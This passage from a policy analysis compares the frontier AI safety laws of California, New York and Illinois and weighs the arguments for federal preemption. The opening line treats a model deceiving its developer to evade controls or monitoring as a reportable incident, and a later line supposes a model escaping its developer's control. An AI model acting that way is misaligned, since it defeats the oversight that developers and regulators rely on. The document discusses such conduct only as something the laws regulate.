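- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

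Deception is the only one of these incidents that a developer must report before any harm occurs. The theft of a frontier model's weights is not reportable until somebody is hurt, even if the model could help make a biological weapon.

New York and Illinois both set a 72-hour deadline, but they do not always count it from the same moment. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York's law uses that test too, but also allows 72 hours from a "determination" that an incident has occurred, and does not make clear which applies if the two dates differ. A company that investigated for three weeks before reaching a formal conclusion might try to rely on the later date.

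If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This rule covers only events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone does not seem to trigger it, even if the thieves are dangerous.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer arranges another reasonable schedule. They matter because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it and doesn't have to publish a transparency report during that time.

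New York and Illinois exempt incident reports and internal-risk summaries from their freedom of information laws, so the public will see little of this material. Instead, the state offices will publish yearly reports with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents, starting in January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois.

### Employees who raise concerns

Illinois forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, or from using contracts to silence them. These employees may report concerns to the state, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk.

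Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must send monthly updates to the person who reported the concern. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but withhold each report from anyone accused in it.

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers who work on risk, but not engineers who build models without working on their risks. Illinois partly closes this gap by amending its general Whistleblower Act, which now protects any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the state's AI law. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on other laws.

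### The Illinois audit

From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days to begin. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience with technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

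The auditor gets access to all the material reasonably needed, including unredacted documents. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

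The audit covers the part of the law on the framework, transparency reports, internal-risk summaries and false statements. It does not cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections. The auditor checks whether the company did what it said it would do, not whether its safeguards are good enough, so a developer that carefully follows a weak framework should pass.

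### State offices and their powers

New York's office can write its own rules, including ones that require more reporting or publication than the RAISE Act does, such as information after an incident, if it decides that this would help safety and transparency. The Act could therefore become more demanding without another vote in the legislature. Neither Illinois nor California gives its agency a comparable general power.

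New York and Illinois also bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. The statement names the developer's owners and its contacts for officials. Developers must renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and failing to file costs $1,000 a day. Neither state checks whether a model is safe before accepting the statement, as a licensing system might.

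Like California, New York may accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule, but only for the incident-reporting duty. Illinois can accept federal compliance for its law more broadly, but the federal rule must also include independent audits substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, those Illinois requires.

Only the state attorney general can sue for the main fines, which apply only to large developers and depend on how serious the violation is. Illinois and New York have the same higher fines for repeat violations, while California applies one cap to every violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalty sections set no fine for failing to do so.

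Private citizens cannot sue under the New York or Illinois law, but both laws leave existing legal rights in place. A person injured by an AI system could still bring an ordinary lawsuit.

### Which Illinois duties begin in 2027

The Illinois statute delays only two duties for developers, the framework and the audit. The rest have no later start date, so they begin when the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. They include transparency reports, incident reports, internal-risk summaries, whistleblower protection, the ban on misleading statements and the disclosure statement. Law firms describe this timetable differently. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says that many substantive duties begin in 2028, while Latham & Watkins refers to "certain obligations", including the audit.

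In 2027, large developers in Illinois must summarize the risk assessments they made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This one-year gap should matter little in practice, because California already requires a framework and New York will from January 2027.

### Independent auditors in California

California has no equivalent of the Illinois audit, but its two bills about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, became law in September 2026.

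Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency must decide by January 1, 2028 how an auditor can become an independent verification organization. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess AI risks, employ qualified people and remain independent of the companies they examine, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Approved organizations may accept payment at market rates from the developers they assess, provided it does not depend on the result. They must report each year on their methods and any funding changes that could affect their independence.

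SB 813 does not require developers to hire one of these organizations or undergo an audit, but they have a modest legal reason to volunteer. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court may consider an audit done to a recognized standard, although the audit does not settle the case. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. That description is accurate for the approval system, but Illinois had already made audits compulsory.

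The mandatory part of AB 1405 applies to auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some requirements.

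Legislators weakened the auditor independence rules while revising the bill. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one while taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore join the company soon after finishing a favorable report, unless another rule prevented it.

Illinois will require its first audits in 2028, a year before California's registry has to open. California may still be approving its first verification organizations when those audits begin, so early Illinois auditors will have to demonstrate their competence by some means other than California's approval.

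### A worked example: stolen model weights

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and offers it nationwide. In its published framework, the developer promises, among other things, that no employee can copy the model's weights without a second person's approval. In early November 2026, it discovers that someone has stolen the weights.

No state requires an incident report at this point, because nobody has been hurt. But if the thief succeeded because the company had not enforced its two-person rule, California could fine the company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. The company would also risk a fine if it kept telling the public that its weights were secure.

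On November 10 the company learns that the thieves used the model to attack a hospital's computers, injuring a patient. The theft is now a critical safety incident, so the company must report it to California's Office of Emergency Services by November 25. If more patients are in imminent danger, it must alert the police or another suitable authority by November 11. New York and Illinois require nothing, since neither state's law is in force.

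Now suppose that the same thing happens in 2028, and the company learns of the injury at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 6.

| | Injury discovered November 10, 2026 | Injury discovered March 6, 2028 | Maximum fine for failing to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services, by November 25 | Office of Emergency Services, by March 21 | $1 million |
| New York | Nothing due | Department of Financial Services office, by 9 a.m. on March 9 | $1 million, or $3 million after an earlier violation |
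| Illinois | Nothing due | Emergency management agency and attorney general, by 9 a.m. on March 9 | $1 million, or $3 million after an earlier violation |

If there is an imminent danger to life, the 24-hour deadline in all three states falls at about 9 a.m. on March 7. Illinois would have set the same 24-hour deadline in 2027, but its framework and yearly audit requirements are new in 2028. The theft does not trigger a special audit, but the next regular one should examine whether the company followed its two-person rule. If the company broke the rule, the auditor would have to describe the failure, and the company would have to publish the report with any permitted redactions.

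A company with no earlier violations that did not report the incident to anyone would face fines of up to $3 million across the three states, or 0.15 percent of its annual revenue. If it had also broken its own framework, the total could reach $10 million, with $2 million in California and $4 million each in New York and Illinois. Skipping the Illinois audit as well could raise the total to $13 million, or 0.65 percent of revenue. These higher totals assume that courts would count one failure connected with the theft as a first violation and the others as later violations, which the New York and Illinois laws do not specify.

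## The case for state laws

Most defenders of the state frontier AI laws would also welcome a federal one. They argue that states should act until Congress does, and that Congress shouldn't remove state rules without replacing them with adequate ones.

### Congress has not acted

Supporters of state laws argue that advanced AI poses risks that call for binding rules now, and that Congress is unlikely to pass such rules soon. They conclude that states should use the power they already have to protect their residents.

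The second premise rests on Congress's long record of inaction. At a Washington conference in February 2026, Wiener said Congress had also failed to pass a privacy law, net neutrality legislation or protections for children on social media, according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026). Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's HB 286, said members of the Congress his own party controls "not only will not act, they can't act", according to NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). At a panel on December 1, 2026, Fiefia and Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), both doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that even the technology lobbyist on the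 panel questioned how comprehensive any federal law would be.

Dan McCay, the Utah state senator whom Fiefia unseated in 2026, rejects the first premise. "The invention of fire, the wheel, cars and the internet did not ruin society", he said in AP's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026), and he is skeptical of attempts to scare people into regulation. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois law in the House, argues that the harms are no longer theoretical. He told WTOP that there had already been an AI-inspired mass shooting and an AI-assisted attack on a water utility. These examples support some kind of regulation, but they don't fit his own law well, because it covers only catastrophic risks and, among cyberattacks, only those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

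*Federalism & Algorithms* (2025), by the Washburn University law professor David Rubenstein, is the fullest scholarly defense of state AI law. Rubenstein argues that states don't have to defer to Congress's inaction, even if Congress chose to leave AI alone, because only federal law can preempt state law. If Congress wants AI to go unregulated, it has to pass a statute to that effect. He also argues that the industry partly created the patchwork of state laws it complains about, because its lobbying against national rules left a gap for the states to fill.

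### A ban with no replacement

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, bases his case on promises the companies have already made. Developers have pledged to take certain precautions, but competition could tempt them to abandon these. Only a law can hold them to their pledges, and a moratorium would stop states from passing one. In Delaware Public Media's *President Trump moves to block state AI laws* (2025), Bores said the RAISE Act was meant to make sure companies "couldn't backslide". He was describing the bill before Governor Hochul's rewrite, when it would still have barred a company from releasing a model that failed the company's own tests.

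Bores and his Senate co-sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, called the proposed ten-year moratorium "abdication" in the New York State Senate's *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*. Wiener called it "absurd" for Congress to do nothing and also forbid the states to act. Past practice in Congress supports their objection. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examined earlier technologies from nuclear power to genetically modified food and found that Congress does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement.

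This argument is strong against a moratorium but weaker against a bill that contains federal duties. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter, released by Americans for Responsible Innovation, opposing the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*, they wrote that the draft would override state laws on AI development without a federal framework to replace them. That is disputed for the frontier laws, which Representative Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize". The complaint is stronger for the other laws the signers named, such as those on models trained on copyrighted works or child abuse material.

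### A standard for the whole country

Supporters also claim that a few large states can protect everyone:

1. A frontier developer builds one model and offers it nationwide.
2. Obeying a large state's law everywhere costs less than leaving the state or running the company differently there.
3. California, New York and Illinois together make up a large market.
4. Developers will therefore follow these states' rules throughout the country.

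Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states have roughly 20 percent of the US population and 40 percent of the country's AI market. WTOP gives no method for the market figure, so it is best treated as rough, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact number. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that large models are fairly uniform products with high upfront costs, which gives developers good reason to want one set of rules. OpenAI has accepted part of the argument. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its global affairs team, told Illinois senators that the three states could help create a "de facto national direction of travel", although she said the federal government was still well placed to lead.

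People in Ohio can read the safety frameworks that companies must publish as easily as people in California can. But incident reports go only to the three states' own offices, so Ohio's officials might learn little about a serious incident, even if the model involved was in use across their state.

The best objection to this argument is that people in other states had no vote on these laws. A Civitas Institute essay argues that it is unfair and undemocratic for one state to decide how leading models work everywhere else. The R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy* warns of a "California effect", in which companies everywhere follow the rules of the strictest large market.

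The Supreme Court has allowed some of this spillover. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in certain conditions, though most of the farms are in other states. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation that such cases do not permit a state to deny all Americans access to a product because of one political community's preferences.

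Frazier's point applies better to SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, which would have barred the release of some models, than to the laws now in force, because publishing a safety framework doesn't deny anyone a product. Supporters can also reply that every state is represented in Congress, which can overrule a state that goes too far. For example, a 2014 Vermont law required labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the requirement took effect, President Obama signed a federal law that replaced it with a far weaker standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins think it makes sense for Congress to intervene when a state's rule is an outlier, flawed in substance and likely to become the national standard. In September 2025, before California enacted SB 53, they found no state AI law that met all three conditions.

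The objection still raises a problem for the common defense of state laws as local self-government. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Schneier, 2025) warns that preemption would leave people's state representatives "powerless to represent" their interests. But if the laws of three states govern AI companies everywhere, people in the other 47 states live under rules their own representatives didn't write.

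### Rules that can change

The next argument is that it is safer for states to write the early rules because they can correct mistakes faster than Congress. AI changes quickly, so the first rules will probably be wrong in places. Several states can try different rules at the same time and amend them the following year, while Congress rarely legislates on technology. Rubenstein argues that lawmakers learn what works sooner when states experiment in parallel. Fiefia opposes even a three-year preemption clause because, he says, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

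States have moved fast. In the 29 months between the introduction of SB 1047 and the signing of the Illinois law, lawmakers tried and abandoned a ban on dangerous releases, shortened the deadline for reporting incidents and brought back independent audits. Wiener expects that audits could return in California under its next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

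It is less clear that these laws were experiments. New York based its final law on California's before California's had taken effect, and Illinois then borrowed from both, which leaves less to learn from comparing them. Rubenstein concedes that if the strictest states set the national standard, the supposed laboratories start to look like one lab with several locations. Wiener himself said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge SB 53.

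Critics also doubt that states have the staff to regulate frontier models. Fu and Phillips-Robins expect federal agencies to hire the necessary technical experts much more easily, and think federal expertise matters most for general-purpose models and extreme risks, which the frontier laws cover. State legislators are short of help too. Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat who has another full-time job, told AP that 166 of her state's 482 registered lobbyists had weighed in on her data privacy bill, which the governor vetoed.

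States have partly made up for this by working together. Priestley and Fiefia lead a task force of younger lawmakers who swap proposals and advice on handling lobbyists, and a separate working group has more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states. Wiener argues that a transparency law lets others do much of the judging, because once companies publish their safety protocols, "the public and experts and everyone else gets to grade" them. Outsiders can grade published frameworks, but a state office needs its own staff or hired help to understand confidential incident reports or summaries of the risks from models used inside a company.

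### Text and pressure for Congress

Some supporters think that passing state laws makes a good federal law more likely. They argue that companies resist federal regulation until they fear a growing number of state rules even more. State laws also give Congress wording that companies have already had to follow.

Car emissions rules are the best precedent for state laws leading to federal ones. After California set the country's first limits on vehicle emissions in the early 1960s, the industry argued that the state was a special case. It asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began to consider their own limits. Congress authorized federal emissions rules in 1965 and overrode state rules in 1967, but let California seek a waiver. Food labeling followed a similar course. Many states considered labeling bills in the late 1980s, and food companies then lobbied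 Congress for a single rule. They got one, but Fu and Phillips-Robins note that it was tough and that states could enforce it.

A bill can have this effect even if it fails. Rubenstein argues that SB 1047 forced OpenAI, Microsoft and Google to reveal that they opposed binding rules for their frontier models, after they had told Congress they favored government oversight. The FRONTIER Act covers risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, the same subjects as the state laws. It also uses their threshold of 10^26 operations, but that is weaker evidence of influence because the number first appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order.

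Successful state laws could also take pressure off Congress. If the three laws stay similar enough for companies to follow one set of practices, the industry has less reason to accept a federal bargain. Carmakers, for example, adapted to two standards. When Congress does respond, it may weaken the rules, as it did with Vermont's food labels. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the best time for a federal law is after conflicting state laws begin to multiply but before they become entrenched. Supporters can fairly say that state laws make Congress more likely to act, but they can't promise that it will act as they want.

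### Allies with other reasons

Many opponents of preemption care little about catastrophic risk. Some conservatives oppose it to protect state sovereignty. Fiefia told Utah activists that defending states' rights matters most when one's own party is in power. The Washington Examiner's *Federalism doesn’t end with artificial intelligence* points out that Republicans have long held that the government closest to the people is the most accountable.

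Others want to protect children. Brandon Guffey, a Republican legislator from South Carolina, said in Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Group of State Lawmakers Condemn Federal AI Preemption Efforts* that a moratorium would serve the world's richest companies "at the expense of our children". Labor unions and civil rights groups fear losing state protections against biased software in hiring, housing and credit. EPIC's Butler, who approaches the question from privacy, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally.

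These reasons do not all support the frontier laws. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) quotes Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, as saying that AI regulation "should be left to the states". But he also distinguished companies that develop models to compete with China from those that sell "sexualized chatbots to kids", and objected to the latter. In November 2026 the National Governors Association asked Congress to let states govern how people use AI and to leave risks of national and international scope to the federal government, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Fiefia took a similar position at the December panel. He wanted states to keep control over child safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He still plans to reintroduce his own frontier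 bill in Utah.

A federal bill that preempted state laws on frontier AI but not those on uses of AI could therefore satisfy some of these allies and leave AI safety groups with less support.

### Doubts among people who share the concern

People who worry about advanced AI also disagree about how much to rely on the states. Riki Parikh, policy director of the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, told NPR that "a federal standard is better than a 50-state patchwork", but that the White House's March 2026 framework did not "earn the right to replace" the states' work. Bores accepts that fifty different standards with no federal law could in theory hold back AI development. When he said so in December 2025, he could point out that only California had a frontier law in force or about to take effect. Two more states have since passed one.

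Scott Wisor, whose Secure AI Project helped shape the Illinois law, worries that the laws require too little. He told WTOP that a company could follow its safety framework, pass its audit and still release something risky. As a next step, he wants outside evaluators to judge whether a model is ready for release.

The sponsors think legislation is moving too slowly. Wiener, Bores, Didech, Gounardes and Mary Edly-Allen, the Illinois law's Senate sponsor, signed a letter asking frontier developers to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, with independent parties to verify it. Wiener's office said the agreement would not replace state, federal or international action, but that companies should act immediately rather than keep racing while governments catch up.

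## The case for a single national rule

Supporters of preemption argue that fifty states cannot sensibly regulate one national market, especially for a technology in which the United States is competing with China. President Trump wrote in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, has complained of fifty states "going in fifty different directions". Hayden (2026) quotes and disputes this remark in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies.

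Supporters disagree about what should replace state law. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to put a ten-year moratorium into the 2025 budget bill, and S&P Global (2025) lists him and the US Chamber of Commerce among those who still wanted one that December. In Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), free-market groups including Americans for Tax Reform and the Abundance Institute ask only for temporary preemption while Congress works out a lasting national law.

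### Commerce and the line between development and use

A model crosses state lines as soon as its developer puts it online. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2024) called AI development "plainly interstate commerce", which the Constitution lets Congress regulate, and cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as a precedent for overriding the states. Few defenders of state laws deny that Congress has this power, but whether it should use it is a separate question. The precedent is also narrower than it sounds, because the 1998 act stopped states from taxing internet access but left them free to enforce laws on fraud, privacy and much else online.

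A better version of the argument rests on the difference between developing a model and using it. If Colorado requires its hospitals to tell patients when AI helps make a decision, hospitals in Texas don't have to change anything. But no company can afford to train one frontier model for Colorado and another for Texas, so a Colorado rule about training would apply in Texas too. Supporters conclude that Congress should govern development and leave most uses to the states. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI startups, has long urged governments to regulate harmful uses rather than development. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act made much the same distinction.

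This line suits hiring software better than it suits catastrophic risk. A state can punish an employer whose software discriminates, and the threat of punishment will make other employers careful. Punishing someone who has used a model to release a pathogen does little for the victims, and if a model escapes its developer's control, there may be no user to punish. AI safety groups therefore want rules that apply before release. The frontier laws also fall on both sides of the line, since they require developers to report incidents involving models already in use.

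### National security and China

National security is the strongest reason for federal control of frontier models. Federal agencies have classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers that no state emergency office can match, as well as powers and contacts that states lack. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier laws, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with five leading developers to evaluate their models before release. In June 2026 the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

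Separate state laws also raise a security concern. From January 2027, developers will send three state offices confidential summaries of the dangers of models they use internally. Each office will have to protect those summaries from foreign spies, and one well-defended federal office would be a smaller target. But federal evaluations are voluntary. If Congress removed the state laws and did nothing else, the federal government would have no right to demand these reports, even though it is best equipped to receive them.

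The argument about China is weaker, at least against the laws enacted so far. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) reports that OpenAI asked the administration in March 2025 to preempt state laws that risked "undermining America's leadership position". A law that banned some releases, as SB 1047 would have done, might have that effect. The enacted laws contain no such ban and can slow an American developer only by taking up its money and staff time, so the argument depends on how much of each they take.

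The trade groups fairly object that SB 53's revenue threshold could exempt a small Chinese laboratory, but a federal law with the same threshold could exempt it too.

### Small firms

A startup with users in a dozen states can face a different set of obligations in each, and it has fewer customers than a large company over which to spread its legal costs. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, attributes the problem to the "lack of consistency" among state rules rather than to any single rule.

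This is a serious argument against inconsistent state laws on how AI is used. For example, a company that makes a companion chatbot may have to check users' ages in one state and not in another. The argument is much weaker against the frontier laws, whose main duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million. A startup that builds its product on another company's model generally has no duties under these laws, though it could pay more if its supplier raised prices to cover compliance.

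Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, complain of the "California effect", where businesses operating nationwide are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws". This fits poorly with the other common complaint, that companies must build fifty versions of a product, because a company that follows the strictest rule everywhere needs only one version. It may reasonably object that the rule is too strict, or that voters elsewhere had no say in it, but neither objection is about the cost of fifty sets of rules.

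### Bills, laws and duties

Sacks supported his remark about fifty directions with a count of 1,200 AI bills introduced in 2026. Bills are a poor measure of what companies have to do, because most bills fail. The Computer & Communications Industry Association repeats its count of 1,134 bills and 131 laws for 2025 in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). The bill count includes some double counting. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) explains that New York and several other states often introduce two companion bills to produce one law, and New York supplied 131 of the 1,134 bills.

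CCIA took its figures from a list dated July 10, 2025. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 that September, so none of the 131 laws is a frontier law. Democratic states do not dominate the list either. Texas had enacted twelve of the laws, North Dakota and Utah ten each, and California three.

Most enacted laws also ask nothing of AI companies. MultiState's year-end review, *2025 State of State AI Policy*, counts 144 laws:

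- 67 dealt with deepfakes.
- 27 contained no mandates, such as laws setting up a task force.
- 22 bound only government bodies.
- 28 placed specific duties on private companies that develop AI or use it in their business.

Only two of the 144, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, were about the safety of frontier models.

Other counts differ because researchers define an AI law differently. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) gives a higher total for 2025, from New York University's Center on Technology Policy. Hayden examined three years of laws. *From Proposal to Passage*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, covers the same three years but includes only laws that directly or indirectly affect private developers and users.

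| Count | Period | Bills introduced | Laws enacted | Laws affecting private developers or business users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA | 2025, to July 10 | 1,134 | 131 | Not counted separately |
| MultiState | 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 28 |
| Brennen | 2025 | Not given | 159 | Not counted separately |
| Hayden | 2023–2025 | Not given | 276 | 33, in 12 states |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 2023–2025 | Not given | Not given | 27, in 14 states |

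By any of these counts, a company faced a few dozen relevant laws at the end of 2025, not 1,200. Many of those few dozen applied to only one industry, such as health insurance or food delivery. A patchwork of that size can still be costly, especially if the laws contradict one another.

### Is a patchwork forming?

Engine counts more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states for the 2026 sessions. Brennen finds that states had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, which had worried businesses most, nearly disappeared after Colorado cut back its own. Connecticut, however, passed a broad AI law, SB 5. According to Broadband Breakfast, CCIA asked the governor to veto it because it could create "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

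The similar concerns behind state legislation, which Hayden sees as a sign of emerging consensus, can still produce incompatible rules. Dean Ball, a policy writer, makes this point in Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026). He had dismissed most of the 2025 bills as harmless, but in early 2026 he found many substantive ones, with several competing approaches to subjects such as pricing algorithms and transparency. He thought a true patchwork was possible and perhaps likely.

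Ball describes three ways in which state law on a subject can develop. States may adopt nearly identical laws. They may settle on a handful of models, of which the strictest usually becomes the national standard. Or they may produce rules too varied to sort into groups. Chatbot laws seem to fall between the last two. Brennen counts fourteen enacted in the first half of 2026, most based on the earlier California and New York laws, but Republican-backed versions are more likely to require strong age checks and parental oversight.

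The frontier laws are much more alike. Analysts at George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center and the consultancy KPMG (2026) share the supporters' view that these laws could set a national standard in practice. The laws could still diverge, since CSIS lists frontier bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that differ on audits, and New York's office can add duties.

### Where the frontier laws differ

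A developer that already obeys California's SB 53 has most of what it needs for New York and Illinois. The remaining differences are these:

| Subject | Strictest rule | Extra work for a company that already obeys SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety incidents | 72 hours to report (New York and Illinois) | Faster investigation, and reports to more offices |
| Safety framework | Description "in detail" (New York) | More drafting, and more promises to keep |
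| Risk summaries | Machine-readable (Illinois) | Another file format |
| Audit | Yearly from 2028 (Illinois) | An auditor's fee, staff time and access to secret documents |
| Whistleblowers | Any employee who reports a violation (Illinois) | Changes to contracts and training for managers |
| Registration | Disclosure statement and a share of administrative costs (New York and Illinois) | Regular filings and payments |
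| New duties | The state office can add some (New York) | Unknown |

None of these rules forbids what another requires. A company that reports within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and one that hires an auditor breaks no law in New York. The three frontier laws therefore do not force developers to choose one state and leave another, as CCIA warns conflicting laws may, but each law adds compliance costs.

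The audit is probably the largest addition. TechNet's complaint about the lack of national standards is also strongest here, because auditors working under different state rules could examine the same safeguards differently. If Michigan passes its own audit requirement, a developer could need two audits or one that satisfies both states.

Suppose that a large developer hires ten people at $300,000 a year each to handle the three laws, and pays an auditor $2 million a year. The total of $5 million would be 1 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold for the main duties, and a quarter of 1 percent for one with $2 billion. These figures are invented, and actual costs could be several times higher, particularly if engineers have to stop other work to answer auditors' questions. But costs would have to reach $50 million a year to take a tenth of the smaller company's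 revenue.

A national rule would remove only part of the cost of complying with state AI laws. Developers would probably do some of the work anyway, since twenty companies signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. Developers that sell in Europe must also follow EU rules, which CSIS describes as covering more models, risks and harms than any US state law. Some of the cost comes from how strict the state laws are, and a federal law with the same duties would keep that cost. Only the cost of differences between states would disappear no matter what the national rule required. For the frontier laws, that cost comes mostly from duplicate filings, separate legal advice and any new rules that New York or other states add.

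Some analysts who usually favor light regulation accept the basic content of these laws. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA has put a price on leaving the states alone. Trevor Wagener, its chief economist, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. He reached $39 billion of this through lower prices from federal contractors:

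1. The government spends about $126 billion a year on professional services such as consulting, or roughly $1.3 trillion over a decade.
2. Workers who use AI are 15 percent more productive, according to CCIA's own research.
3. Preemption would raise the use of AI among contractors by 20 percent.
4. Contractors would therefore become 3 percent more productive (20 percent of 15 percent) and pass the whole saving on to the government.

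The third step is a guess, and the calculation counts 20 of every 100 workers as new AI users. If half of contractors' staff already use AI and preemption increases that number by a fifth, only 10 of every 100 are new users, and the saving falls to about $20 billion. The saving is smaller still if contractors keep some of the gain as profit.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener starts from a projection by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise US output by 1.5 percent by 2035. He spreads the increase evenly over ten years, for a total of about $3.2 trillion in extra output, and assumes the Treasury collects 17.3 percent of it.

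The Penn Wharton projection estimates the effect of AI, not of preemption, as Knowledge at Wharton makes clear, but Wagener credits preemption with all of it. His calculation therefore implies that if the state laws remained, AI would add nothing to the economy before 2036. Yet he writes that without preemption only "most" of the benefits would slip beyond the ten-year period, and he assumes only a 20 percent effect on the use of AI when he calculates the contractors' savings.

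The result changes greatly under other assumptions. The figures below use Wagener's yearly output and tax rate and vary only the assumed effect of state laws.

| Assumed effect | Extra federal revenue, 2026–2035 |
|---|---|
| State laws prevent all of AI's gain until after 2035 (CCIA's assumption) | $561 billion |
| Preemption adds 20 percent to the gain | $112 billion |
| State laws delay the gain by one year | $97 billion |
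| Preemption adds 5 percent to the gain | $28 billion |
| Preemption adds 1 percent to the gain | $6 billion |
| State laws have no effect on the gain | Nothing |

Wagener calls his estimate conservative because he uses the lowest of four forecasts of AI's economic effect. The forecast is conservative, but his choice of forecast affects the estimate much less than his decision to attribute the entire gain to preemption.

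An earlier version shows how unstable the method is. In CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (May 2025), Wagener put the benefit at up to $269 billion, including $204 billion from taxes. He used a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would add 0.4 percentage points to growth each year, and counted this as the same extra $120 billion of output in every year of the decade. But growth accumulates, so each year's gain should come on top of the previous year's. Counted that way, the same forecast gives about $1.1 trillion in extra tax. Six months later, CCIA used a different forecast and its total more than doubled. Neither version measured how state laws affect the use of AI.

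The estimate also assumes that Congress would remove every state law aimed at AI, so it is of little use for judging a bill that displaced only the frontier laws. Supporters of such a bill would have to explain how requiring safety reports from a few large developers keeps other businesses, such as accounting firms, from using AI. If Congress replaced the state duties with federal ones, the cost of the federal duties would reduce the saving.

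### Other figures for the cost of compliance

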